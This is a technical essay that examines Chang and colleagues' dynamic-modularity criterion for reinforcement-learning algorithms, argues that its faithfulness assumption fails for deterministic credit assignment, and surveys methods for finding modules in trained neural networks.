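Action-value methods estimate the Q-value of each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of the actions to raise the expected return. The best-known example is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

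A single function usually computes the whole policy, so it is hard to ask whether the choice of door A can change separately from the choice of door B. The test therefore uses the framework from *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), which gives each action its own function. Each function takes the state and returns a number called a bid, and a fixed rule picks an action from the bids. In an action-value method, the bid is the estimated Q-value. In a policy-gradient method, the bid sets the action's probability, and the rule samples an action from these probabilities. These bidding functions are the components tested for modularity.

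### Modularity for components that change

Components with separate, randomly initialized weights are independent at the start, so they satisfy static modularity. They soon come to share information during training. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has mastered the three rooms will value door C in the last room at 1, door B in the middle room at 0.99 and door A in the first room at about 0.98. All three values come from the same reward, so knowing one helps to describe the others. Components have to be coordinated to solve a task together, so this shared information isn't a fault in the algorithm.

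Chang and colleagues therefore look at what each update adds. An algorithm has dynamic modularity if, for any two components j and k,

I(new fʲ : new fᵏ | x, f) = 0,

up to a constant. Here f stands for all the components before the update, and x is the execution trace, which records the states, bids, choices and rewards of the latest run. Conditioning on both is meant to set aside the history that the components share and leave only what the update introduces. The definition covers one update at a time. Over many updates, the components become dependent even in a modular algorithm, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

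Each round of learning starts with credit assignment, which takes the trace and the current components and produces updates δ₁, …, δ_T for the steps of the run. In most modern methods these are gradients. An update rule then adds up the updates that belong to each component and uses the total to change that component alone. The modularity constraint applies to credit assignment, and requires that

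K(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = K(δ₁ | x, f) + … + K(δ_T | x, f),

again up to a constant. Describing the updates together must save nothing over describing them one by one. The same goes for updates to different components at a single step.

Chang and colleagues prove that dynamic modularity holds throughout training exactly when the components are independent at the start and credit assignment satisfies this constraint. The proof goes round by round. If the components are independent given the previous round, and their updates are independent too, then applying each component's own update keeps the components independent, because separate calculations on unrelated strings don't create shared information. Dependent updates make the components dependent, except in special cases such as updates of zero, so different starting weights are not enough by themselves.

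### One graph for acting and learning

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so Chang and colleagues can't check the constraint directly and look for d-separation instead. Researchers in causal discovery use independences to find the graph, whereas here the programmer who wrote the algorithm already has the graph and the goal is to find the independences.

Drawing that graph is awkward because each component is a function that turns a state into a bid while the agent acts, but is data that the update rule reads and rewrites while the agent learns. D-separation applies to the variables of a single graph, and a function in a causal graph normally isn't a variable.

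The solution is to treat applying a function as an operation of its own. APPLY takes a function and an input and returns the function's output, so APPLY(f, s) = f(s). The operation itself never changes, and f becomes an ordinary variable with an arrow into the output, just like s. One round of learning then goes as follows:

1. The components and the first state go into APPLY, which produces the bids, the choice, the reward and the next state. (APPLY includes the rules of the environment.) The components and the next state go into APPLY again, and so on until the run ends.
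2. The trace and the components go into credit assignment. Anything it calculates along the way, such as a sum or a maximum, becomes a variable in the graph. Its outputs are the updates.
3. A second fixed operation, UPDATE, combines each component with its own updates to make the new component.
4. The new components go into APPLY at the start of the next round.

Chang and colleagues call the result an algorithmic causal model of learning. They show that it satisfies the algorithmic Markov condition, assuming that APPLY and UPDATE are short, fixed programs.

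### The criterion

Under the modularity criterion, if the graph is faithful, the modularity constraint holds exactly when the trace and the current components d-separate each update from all the others.

Applying the test means looking for forks inside credit assignment. Suppose the algorithm calculates a quantity S and uses it in the updates for both door A and door B. Conditioning on the trace and the components leaves the path δ_A ← S → δ_B open, because S is in neither, so the algorithm fails. If the algorithm uses S in only one update, every remaining path between the updates goes through the trace or the components. Conditioning on them blocks those paths, so the algorithm passes.

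The algorithmic Markov condition is enough to show that an algorithm passes the test, without assuming faithfulness, because it implies that d-separated updates are independent. Showing that an algorithm fails also requires algorithmic faithfulness, because an open path allows two updates to share information but doesn't guarantee that they do. Chang and colleagues adopt faithfulness as a postulate and leave aside violations that arise from particular training data, though it isn't obvious that the postulate suits quantities that a program calculates from known inputs.

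### The normalizing sum in policy gradients

A policy-gradient method has to turn its preferences into probabilities that add up to 1. It usually does this with a softmax, which gives action a the probability

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / (the sum of exp(θ) over all actions),

where θₐ is the preference for a. The sum in the denominator enters the update for every action. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, write out the standard update for a one-step problem. If the reward is R and the agent's estimate of its average reward is b, the preference for the chosen action changes in proportion to (R − b)(1 − π), and the preference for every other action in proportion to −(R − b)π, with π standing for that action's own probability.

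An agent chooses among three doors, each with a preference of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/3. If it opens the first door and gets a reward 1 above average, the updates are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. If the first door's preference were 2, its probability would be 0.79 and the updates would be 0.21, −0.11 and −0.11. The updates for the other two doors change even though their preferences stay at 0. The normalizing sum is a shared hidden variable, and Chang and colleagues conclude that all policy-gradient methods fail the criterion.

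"All" seems too strong. Garg and colleagues derive a different estimator, equivalent to leaving the normalizing sum out of the gradient. In a one-step problem, it changes only the preference for the chosen action, by an amount proportional to R − b. If b is the true average reward, the expected change is the same as in the standard update, so this is still a policy-gradient method. The normalizing sum still affects which action the agent chooses, but it no longer links the updates. In longer tasks, a method that used this estimator with whole returns would still fail the test, because of the returns.

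### Whole returns and single steps

Temporal-difference methods learn by comparing each bid with what happened afterwards. A multi-step method compares it with the rewards from several later steps, often all of them. A single-step method uses only the next reward and the bids in the next state. In Q-learning, for example, the update for the chosen action is

reward + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (own bid).

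The table shows both kinds of update for an agent that has learned, without discounting, to bid 1 for each of the three doors. In the run shown, door C unexpectedly gives no reward.

| Door | Bid | Update from the whole return | Update from a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The updates in the third column all use the same sum of rewards, so one disappointing reward lowers all three bids. Multi-step methods fail the test because this sum is a shared hidden variable. This includes generalized advantage estimation, which PPO programs commonly use to blend returns over different numbers of steps.

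The trace of the single-step update includes the reward and the action's own bid. The only hidden variable is the highest bid in the next state. If no two visited states lead to the same next state, that bid enters only one update and the method passes.

A run with a cycle breaks this condition. If the agent enters the middle room and then tries the wrong door, it stays there. Both steps lead to the same state, so both updates use the highest bid in that state. Chang and colleagues set cycles aside as special cases, much as they do violations of faithfulness. The best route through the rooms has no cycles, but an agent that picked at random between two doors in each room would avoid them only one time in eight.

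The criterion concerns only whether updates share information, so an algorithm can meet it and still update the wrong component. In the taqueria, the review arrives after Alfredo has wrapped the burrito, so a single-step method would first lower the bid for wrapping it. Remy's bid for adding the meat would fall only on a later burrito, once the lower bid for wrapping had become part of its target.

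### Separate weights

An algorithm that meets the criterion also needs components that start out independent, so they cannot share weights. The deep Q-network (DQN), for example, fails this requirement because it computes the Q-values of all actions with one network. Q-learning with a table gives each action its own column, so the actions share nothing. The same is true of tabular SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the bid for the next action the agent actually takes instead of the highest bid.

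| Method | Independent updates | Separate components | Dynamic modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a softmax, such as PPO | No | Usually not | No |
| Multi-step temporal difference | No | Sometimes | No |
| DQN | Yes, without cycles | No | No |
| Q-learning or SARSA with a table | Yes, without cycles | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes, without cycles | Yes | Yes |

Chang and colleagues knew of only one method with neural networks that qualified, the cloned Vickrey society (CVS). They note that other single-step methods would also qualify if each action had its own network.

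CVS, which comes from the 2020 paper, treats every step as an auction. The highest bidder carries out its action and pays the second-highest bid. In return it collects the reward plus the discounted highest bid at the next step, as if it were selling the new state to the next winner. Its gain is therefore

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now).

A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what winning is worth. Each action also has two bidders with the same weights, the "clones" in the name. The top two bids are then about equal, the winner pays roughly what it bid, and the gain has the same form as the Q-learning update. In 2020, Chang and colleagues proved that if every bidder bids its action's optimal Q-value, none can gain by bidding differently, and the system follows an optimal policy.

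Without clones, the auction can keep choosing the worse action. If two bidders value winning at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

### Nine changes to a task

Chang and colleagues tested whether dynamic modularity helps an agent adapt when one decision in a learned sequence becomes wrong. They compared CVS with PPO and with PPOF, a version of PPO that computes each action's preference with a separate network. PPOF starts with independent components, but a softmax links their updates.

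The tasks have three shapes:

- In a chain, the agent makes three decisions in a row, A → B → C.
- With a common ancestor, it always starts with A and then needs B or C, depending on the key it finds.
- With a common descendant, it starts with A or B and always ends with C.

Each shape has three altered versions, each of which changes a single decision, which makes nine transfer settings. In the chain, the correct sequence becomes F → B → C, A → E → C or A → B → D. The agents trained on the original task for ten million samples, about twice as many as they needed, and then continued training on the altered one. Chang and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

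CVS adapted with fewer samples than PPO and PPOF in all nine settings, although the three methods had learned the original tasks at similar speeds. In the chain, its advantage was larger the later the changed decision came. When only the last decision changed, PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as CVS, and PPOF needed 6.1 times as many. (An agent had finished learning once its return stayed within 0.01 of the best possible value for 30 rounds of 4,096 samples.)

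The bids suggest that this is because a run without a reward counts against every decision in it. After the last decision changed, PPOF's preferences for the correct doors in the first two rooms fell and then recovered, as if Colette had stopped heating tortillas because of the reviews and later realized her mistake.

The PPOF result also shows that separate networks explain only part of the difference. The two ratios imply that PPO needed about 2.3 times as many samples as PPOF, but PPOF still needed six times as many as CVS.

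### What else could explain the gap

CVS and PPOF differ in how they choose actions as well as in whether their updates are independent. CVS learns values and chooses by auction, while PPOF learns probabilities and chooses through a softmax. Garg and colleagues show that, regardless of whether updates are independent, a softmax policy can be slow to adapt because once it gives one action a much higher probability than the others, it rarely selects them and its updates shrink almost to zero.

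In one test, an agent had three actions, and only the third gave a reward. The agent started with a preference of 10 for the first action and 0 for the other two. With those preferences, it had about a 4% chance of trying the third action at all in 1,000 steps, and the standard estimator learned nothing. The estimator without the normalizing constant did learn, but only when the rewards were noisy, because the noise was needed to move the agent away from the first action.

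They found a similar difference in a driving simulation when they swapped the left and right controls halfway through. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the agent with the standard estimator never recovered, while the one with the new estimator did.

Garg and colleagues didn't test PPO. Chang and colleagues' programs also included an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its choices. This should counteract the problem, although such a bonus did little for the standard estimator in Garg and colleagues' tests. Slow exploration could explain why PPOF took so long to find door D, but it doesn't readily explain why the preferences for A and B fell. That drop fits the shared return better. Both problems may have contributed.

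The programs also had more in common than the theory implies, because CVS trains each of its bidders with PPO. Chang and colleagues list generalized advantage estimation, which fails the criterion, among the settings for all three methods. In the 2020 design, each bidder learns only from its immediate gain, which would keep the steps separate. If the bidders instead used advantages that spanned several steps, Chang and colleagues tested a less modular CVS than the one they analysed. They do say that their proofs concern the causal structure of the methods and not particular programs.

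Two further comparisons, which Chang and colleagues did not run, would help separate these explanations. SARSA with one network per action would show whether the auction matters, and SARSA with a single shared network would show what independent updates achieve without separate components. Chang and colleagues also left out off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, because researchers still understood too little about what affects how these methods learn.

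### Small tasks

The agents in these experiments made at most three correct decisions in a row, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. At this size, researchers can watch individual bids change and rule out many other influences, so the tasks are good for checking whether the proposed mechanism operates at all. They provide little evidence about how large the benefit would be in other settings.

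They also suit a modular method, because only one decision ever has to change. A single-step method passes information about a reward back one decision at a time, so in a long task where most decisions had become wrong, a method that used whole returns might adapt faster.

Counting samples also somewhat overstates the advantage of CVS. It took about six hours to train on ten million samples, compared with three for PPO and PPOF. If CVS also took twice as long per sample during transfer, its 13.9-fold and 6.1-fold advantages in samples were about sevenfold and threefold in time.

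The 2020 paper offers some evidence from a less artificial task. An agent had to open a red door and then reach a green goal, choosing among three skills it had already learned. Chang and colleagues then moved the reward to a blue goal. CVS adapted faster than a PPO agent that chose among the same skills, and its weights changed less, both in how many changed and by how much. The researchers called the comparison of weights suggestive but not comprehensive.

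### Returning to an earlier task

An agent that can change one component without disturbing the rest should also forget less. Chang and colleagues tested this with two tasks. The first requires action A and then C, the second requires B and then D, and a bit in the state indicates which task the agent is in. The agents learned the first task, then the second, and then went back to the first.

CVS relearned the first task with less than a tenth of the samples that PPO needed, even though both had first learned it at about the same speed. PPO seemed to have overwritten its preferences for A and C while learning a task that used neither.

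PPOF was as slow as PPO to learn the second task, but it matched CVS when it returned to the first. Its updates were still linked, so independent updates can't have preserved the old behaviour. Separate networks seem to have been enough, as Chang and colleagues say. They call for a theory of when independent updates matter more than separate networks. Chang's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Neural Software Abstractions*, repeats these experiments and still lists that theory as future work.

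## Whether the test can prove a lack of modularity

Using the modularity criterion to show that an algorithm is modular requires only the algorithmic Markov condition. Showing that an algorithm lacks modularity also requires algorithmic faithfulness, because an open path between two updates doesn't guarantee that they share information.

Chang and colleagues rely on the faithfulness assumption whenever they conclude that a method isn't modular. For policy-gradient and multi-step methods, they prove only that a hidden variable, such as the normalizing sum or the sum of rewards, enters several updates. This shows that the graph has a fork, but not that PPO's updates share information with each other once one knows the trace and the components, which is what the modularity constraint is about.

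Chang and colleagues defend faithfulness by citing Meek's theorem for ordinary causal models, and they say that work on an algorithmic version is ongoing. But credit assignment is a computer program, and programs have many variables that are exactly determined by other variables. Such variables can violate faithfulness without any coincidence.

### When one variable fixes another

The energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature, and the temperature affects the reading on a slightly inaccurate thermometer. The temperature and the reading are independent given the energies, even though the causal graph has an arrow from one to the other, because anyone who knows the energies can calculate the temperature.

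Given the temperature, the energies don't help predict the reading either. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, use a similar example, with a list of numbers, their average and a noisy copy of the average, to show that such systems generally have no faithful graph. A faithful graph would have to d-separate the reading from the energies given the temperature, and from the temperature given the energies. Any graph that does both has no open path from the reading to either one, but the reading depends on both.

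PC would delete both of the reading's edges and leave the thermometer unconnected. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) notes that PC is unsound when some relations are deterministic. Several algorithms add tests to detect such relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), they still identify only an equivalence class. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) says that only an intervention can identify a deterministic variable, because its parents can replace it in any conditional distribution.

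Near-determinism is common in some kinds of data. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes it as expected wherever measurements come from neighbouring grid points, as in Earth system science. The measure-zero argument is little help here. Probability tables that contain only zeros and ones have zero volume among all possible tables, but they are normal in software.

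### Two scores and their sum

The modularity constraint requires the updates to be independent given the trace and the current components. In the theory, credit assignment calculates the updates from exactly these inputs. If it uses a fixed, short program, anyone who has the inputs can calculate every update, so knowing one update adds nothing new about another, whatever the graph looks like.

This objection to the criterion seems to be unpublished, so it deserves more suspicion than the theorems it draws on. But the principle behind it is old. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) states that any random variable determined by a set of observations is independent of everything else given those observations.

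Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with scores of 2 and 3. It picks each action with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum, which is 5. It picks the first action and gets a reward 1 above average. The policy-gradient updates are then

first score: 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3

second score: −1/5 = −0.2

Both updates use the sum, so the graph has a fork there and the algorithm fails the criterion. Whether one update says anything about the other depends on what one already knows:

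| Already known, besides the formula and the reward | First update | What hearing "−0.2" adds |
|---|---|---|
| The first score | 1/2 − 1/sum | The sum is 5, so the first update is 0.3 |
| Both scores | 0.3 | Nothing |

The constraint assumes that one knows both scores. In terms of description lengths, K(δ₁ | x, f), K(δ₂ | x, f) and K(δ₁, δ₂ | x, f) can't be much longer than the program that calculates the updates, even if the scores have a million digits each. The two sides of the constraint are therefore equal up to a constant. (One also has to say which update one wants, but for a run of fixed length that cost is constant too.)

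The same reasoning applies to whole returns. It also applies to the new components, because UPDATE is also a short program. Two components with identical weights would satisfy the formula for dynamic modularity after a single update. DQN would then pass too, provided the trace includes all the data it learns from. That contradicts the theorem that makes independent starting weights a requirement.

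The modularity criterion isn't false, because it only applies if the graph is faithful. But graphs with deterministic steps usually aren't faithful. Even the graph for Q-learning is unfaithful, since an arrow joins the highest next bid to the update, and the inputs determine both. Q-learning still passes the test, because passing requires only the Markov condition, but passing doesn't mean much if every algorithm satisfies the constraint.

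### Short functions or long ones

Whether the objection succeeds depends on an assumption that Chang and colleagues state in two incompatible ways. The assumption is about the internal functions of credit assignment, the steps that produce its hidden variables. In Lemma 4 of the main text, they assume that these functions do *not* have constant length. In Assumption 3 of the appendix, they assume that the functions do have constant length, on the grounds that these are operations such as addition and multiplication.

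If the appendix is right, the objection is correct. A fixed procedure made of short steps is a short program, so the inputs determine every update. The appendix's next assumption, that the graph is faithful, is then false for any algorithm whose credit assignment has a hidden variable.

The lemma is right only if an internal function can contain information of its own. The lemma's proof treats each function like one of the independent extra inputs in Janzing and Schölkopf's model. Suppose the step that calculates the sum also adds a long random number in its source code. Someone who has only the trace and the components can't reproduce the result, and both updates depend on that number, so the updates can share information. A negative verdict could then be correct, although proving it would still require assuming faithfulness. But ordinary addition contains no such number, so the lemma's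 assumption doesn't fit the normalizing sum.

Real programs may also keep information in other places outside the trace and the components. PPO usually compares the reward with an estimate, b, from a separate value network. Suppose the reward is 1, b has many digits, and neither the trace nor the components include b. The updates in the example become 0.3 × (1 − b) and −0.2 × (1 − b), so either one can be calculated from the other. PPO would then violate the constraint because of the value network, not the normalizing sum. Counting the value network among the components would remove the dependence again.

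The optimizer can have the same effect. Chang and colleagues used Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages can carry shared information from earlier rounds into the new components, even if the latest updates are independent. Whether an algorithm passes the test would then depend on which of its stored numbers we condition on, which seems a poor basis for calling PPO less modular than CVS.

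### Independence that comes from training

Chang and colleagues discuss one way faithfulness can fail. The training data might make some parameters independent even though the graph connects them, and they cite three studies of trained networks that suggest this happens. They call such cases "non-generic" and set them aside because they want results that hold for any training data.

This resembles the measure-zero argument and has the same weakness that argument has for regulated systems. Training keeps changing the parameters to reduce the errors, rather than drawing them at random. In the undiscounted version of the three-room task, once the agent bids 1 for each correct door, a successful run produces three updates of zero, whether the method uses whole returns or single steps. Zeros share no information, so both methods satisfy the constraint on that run.

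Chang and colleagues mention zero updates as an exception that is unlikely to hold in every round unless something imposes it. Training pushes updates towards zero, but early updates are usually far from it. So the exception can't make PPO modular throughout training, though it may well be typical of agents that have finished learning.

Designers can also train for separation directly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used PPO to train policies in small grid worlds, with a distance-dependent penalty on connections. Stronger penalties produced more isolated modules. The modules are in the network's wiring rather than its updates, but they show that a method can fail the criterion and still produce a network that is modular in another sense.

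Chang and colleagues also call runs with cycles non-generic, which is harder to accept because their own tasks produce many of them. In the task behind the 13.9-fold result, the last room now contains the key for door D. If the agent opens door C, as it did in the original task, it stays in the same room. This cycle links the updates for B and C. The theory therefore excludes a situation that agents are likely to face as soon as the task changes.

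Batches make the problem worse. The theory covers one run at a time, but the programs collected 4,096 samples before each round of updates, which is more than 1,300 runs through the three rooms if the agent makes no mistakes. A single wrong door in the middle or last room, anywhere in the batch, can link the updates for two doors. If a fork is enough to fail an algorithm, CVS will fail on most batches while it is still exploring. Otherwise, the normalizing sum is no reason to fail PPO.

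### Rules that account for determinism

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl worked on separation rules for deterministic variables around 1990. Their best-known rule is D-separation, with a capital D. To apply it, one lists the conditioning variables, adds every deterministic variable whose direct causes are all on the list, and repeats this addition until no more variables qualify. A chain or a fork is blocked if its middle variable is on the final list, even if nobody observed that variable.

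*Causal Networks* (2013) describes a closely related rule called ID-separation. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) gets the same effect by redrawing the graph so that arrows from a deterministic variable start at its direct causes. In the two-action example, this would replace the arrows from the sum with arrows from the two scores, which are already in the conditioning set.

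*Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) contains a smaller version of almost the same case. Two variables, x and y, have a common cause, w. Knowing another variable, z, doesn't d-separate x from y, but it does D-separate them if w is deterministic. A rule in Mooij's *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) uses the same kind of list and also handles systems with feedback loops.

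For a learning algorithm, the list starts with the trace and the components, then adds the sum of the scores, the return and the highest next bid, and finally the updates. D-separation therefore passes every algorithm that calculates its updates from those inputs alone.

Sources disagree about whether D-separation finds every independence. Shachter presents a theorem that it finds all those the network represents, while *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) says that it doesn't fully characterize the independences that deterministic relations create. Both can be right, because the theorem concerns independences that hold for every choice of functions, and particular functions can add more. For example, if Y is twice X, then Y also determines X, which the graph doesn't show. Garrabrant and colleagues say that D-separation misses the independence in their averaging example,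 but Shachter's version finds it by also applying the rule to the variables at the ends of a path.

Garrabrant's own solution does without the graph. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he argued to Filan that if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to. A finite factored set describes the possible states of a system as combinations of independent factors, much as five bits describe the 32 binary strings of length five. Every variable is a function of the factors, so a sum or an average is a variable like any other.

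Factored space models apply this idea to probability distributions. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the variables are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. For example, if two coins are fair, the first coin's result is independent of whether the coins match. But the two variables are not structurally independent, because both histories include the first coin, and their independence depends on the second coin being fair.

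Conditioning can expand a history or empty it. If we learn that the two coins match, each coin's history comes to include both coins, because the result of one now fixes the other. In the two-action example, if the two scores are the factors and the reward is fixed, each update's history contains both scores before conditioning. Once the scores are known, each update has only one possible value, so its history is empty, and two empty histories can't overlap. Factored spaces represent determinism properly, but they still imply, as D-separation does, that the updates are independent.

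### A graded measure

These repairs give the right answer about independence, but hardly any algorithm can fail the resulting test. Chang and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a softer penalty on shared information. They also call for a theory that applies to particular strings on a particular machine, since their results hold only as strings grow longer. A softer penalty wouldn't be enough on its own, because a measure that still conditioned on all the inputs would give every deterministic algorithm a score of about zero.

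No published reply to the criterion seems to discuss its use of faithfulness, and other researchers have approached modularity differently. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) says that the term is hard to define because people associate it with so many properties, such as modules being replaceable, reusable or specialized. It uses a minimal definition, that a modular thing can be broken down into parts. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, point out that a credit signal can improve a component's own loss without adding useful information or improving economic results. They propose comparing such signals with controls that have equal information and checking the effects on later outcomes.

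A programmer can also measure interaction by changing an input and seeing which updates change. In the undiscounted three-room task, for example, removing the reward for door C lowers all three updates when they use whole returns, but only the update for C when they use single steps. This measure captures the complaint about Colette and the angry reviews better than conditional independence does. It also doesn't require faithfulness, because the programmer can rerun the calculation and compare the results.

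Single-step methods wouldn't get a perfect score, though. Raising the bid for C by 0.5 raises the update for B by 0.5, because B's target is the highest bid in the next room. In the two-action example, raising the first score from 2 to 7 changes the second update from −0.2 to −0.1. Anyone designing a useful measure would have to decide which inputs matter and how large a response is too large. They would also have to test it on more tasks to find out whether agents with weaker interactions really adapt faster.

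## Finding modules in trained networks

Chang and colleagues test a learning algorithm before anyone runs it. Other researchers start from a trained network and look for separate parts inside it. If they found such parts, they could study, monitor or remove one without worrying about the rest.

As in credit assignment, conditional independence is little help here because a network's input determines the activation (output value) of every unit. Researchers therefore examine the weights, how activations vary across many inputs, or what happens when they change a unit from outside.

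### Clustering by weights or by behaviour

The simplest approach treats the network as a graph and looks for groups of units with large weights within groups and small weights between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, score a layer by the share of its total squared weight that lies inside clusters. The clusters they found in an ordinary image classifier scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for two random clusters.

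Weight clustering uses faithfulness in reverse. Faithfulness implies that variables joined by an arrow are dependent, and weight clustering assumes that units joined by a large weight work together. This assumption can be wrong, for example when a unit's bias keeps it switched off for every input. Such a unit passes nothing on, no matter how large its outgoing weights are.

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with an extra reward for keeping weights inside clusters. A small transformer trained this way still learned modular addition perfectly, with each of its components completely divided into clusters. We can tell that the clusters within a component are separate without assuming faithfulness, because a missing connection can't carry influence.

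Units can also share a function when no weight connects them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by what they do. They trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, and clustered the 64 units in each hidden layer. Their upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations. Their downstream measures compare how units affect the output, for example whether changing one unit alters another's effect on the network's error.

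The upstream measures usually agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it is poor evidence of anything the networks had learned.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout, a training method that switches off random units, to lower the modularity score by spreading functions out. Instead, it raised the score more than any other setting they tried, because it made units into near-copies of one another. These near-copies form clear clusters, but most people would not call such clusters modules.

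Clustering by covariance assumes that uncorrelated units are separate. That assumption fails for the exclusive-or of two fair coins, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise measures can miss groups of this kind. Their measure of joint effects on the error makes a similar assumption, because it averages over inputs before taking the absolute value. Two units score zero if they strengthen each other's effects on half of the inputs and weaken them equally on the other half.

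### Measuring what one part sends to another

In *Selection Theorems*, Callum McDougall (2022) describes a project with Lucius Bushnaq and a collaborator named Avery on how to measure modularity and what produces it. They wanted a measure of the information that parts of a network exchange.

Ordinary mutual information can't measure how much two parts of a network communicate, because they can share information without exchanging any. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in photographs, and ducks cast many of the shadows. The two counts will be correlated even if entirely separate parts of the network produce them. Conditioning on the photograph removes the correlation, but it would also remove any sign of communication, since the photograph determines every activation in the network.

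Their solution is to intervene. One records how often part B takes each value b on the training data, then runs the network again with B set to values drawn from the same distribution but unrelated to the input. The information that B sends to C is then

the sum over b and c of P(b) · P(c | do(b)) · log₂[P(c | do(b)) / P(c)],

where do(b) stands for setting B to b from outside. If separate parts count the ducks and the shadows, changing the duck count leaves the shadow count alone, and the measure is correctly zero.

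To find modules, one would look for the split of the network with the least exchange. The modularity score is the average exchange over all splits, divided by this minimum. A single layer of 64 units has about nine billion billion two-way splits, so one would have to sample them. The three researchers presented the formula as a first attempt and had tried it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

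The formula also treats zero bits as no communication, which is similar to assuming faithfulness. If C is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, A and B, the formula gives zero bits, although changing B always changes C. One could avoid this by measuring the response separately for each input and then averaging the bits. In this example, B determines C once A is fixed, so the result is one bit.

### When training separates the sources

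None of these measures explains why a network would have separate parts. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can separate variables in their data even when those variables are not independent.

Dorrell and colleagues study networks that encode several sources, such as an animal's position and the location of a reward. A representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source. Earlier work had proved that independent sources lead to modular representations in networks whose activity can't be negative and that use as little energy as possible, two features borrowed from biology. Dorrell and colleagues found the exact condition for modularity in a linear network that must reproduce its sources perfectly, with energy measured by squared activity and squared weights.

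The condition arises because neurons need a bias to keep their activity from falling below zero, and that bias adds to the activity penalty. Suppose two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of 0 and a minimum of −1. Two separate neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, each need a bias of 1. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest value of the sum. If both sources are sometimes −1 together, b must be 2. If the sum never falls below −1, b can be 1. The rest of the activity penalty is the same either way, so only the squared biases differ. They add up to 2 for the separate neurons, compared with 4 for the mixed neuron in the first case and 1 in the second.

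For two sources with their means subtracted, the best representation is modular exactly when

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ · cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. (This assumes that each source extends at least as far above its mean as below it. If one doesn't, its sign can be flipped.) The condition also has a geometric form. Plot the data with one source on each axis and stretch a rubber band around the points. In the uncorrelated example above, the band must enclose the circle of radius 1. In general it must enclose an ellipse that depends on the minimums and the covariance.

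Three small datasets show how this differs from independence:

| Values of (s₁, s₂) | Correlation | Independent? | Best neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often | 0 | Yes | Separate |
| The same four, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) 40% of the time each and the others 10% each | 0.6 | No | Separate |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 0 | No | Mixed |

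Independence is sufficient because independent sources produce every combination of extreme values. Only the combinations matter, though, and the second dataset has them all despite its correlation. Clustering units by covariance on that dataset would wrongly put the two neurons in one module, because their activations have a correlation of 0.6. Each neuron encodes a different source, and removing either wouldn't affect the other.

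In a simulation, deleting a single data point switched the best representation from separate to mixed. Across many random datasets, the condition correctly predicted which representations would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern, but less sharply. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden layer encoded them in separate units, but only if training penalized large activations and weights. Removing more combinations of answers from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid increased the mixing. Changes that made the answers just as dependent but kept the corners caused less mixing.

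Dorrell and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. Networks that generated two waves represented them in separate neurons if the ratio of the frequencies was irrational. If one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, the waves never reached certain combinations of extremes, and the neurons mixed them. In another task, a network tracked its own position and its displacement from a reward. It used separate neurons for the two when some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but mixed them when every room used the same two fixed reward sites.

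In another experiment, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects could miss the module for the third, because its neurons would seem to respond to a mixture of the other two.

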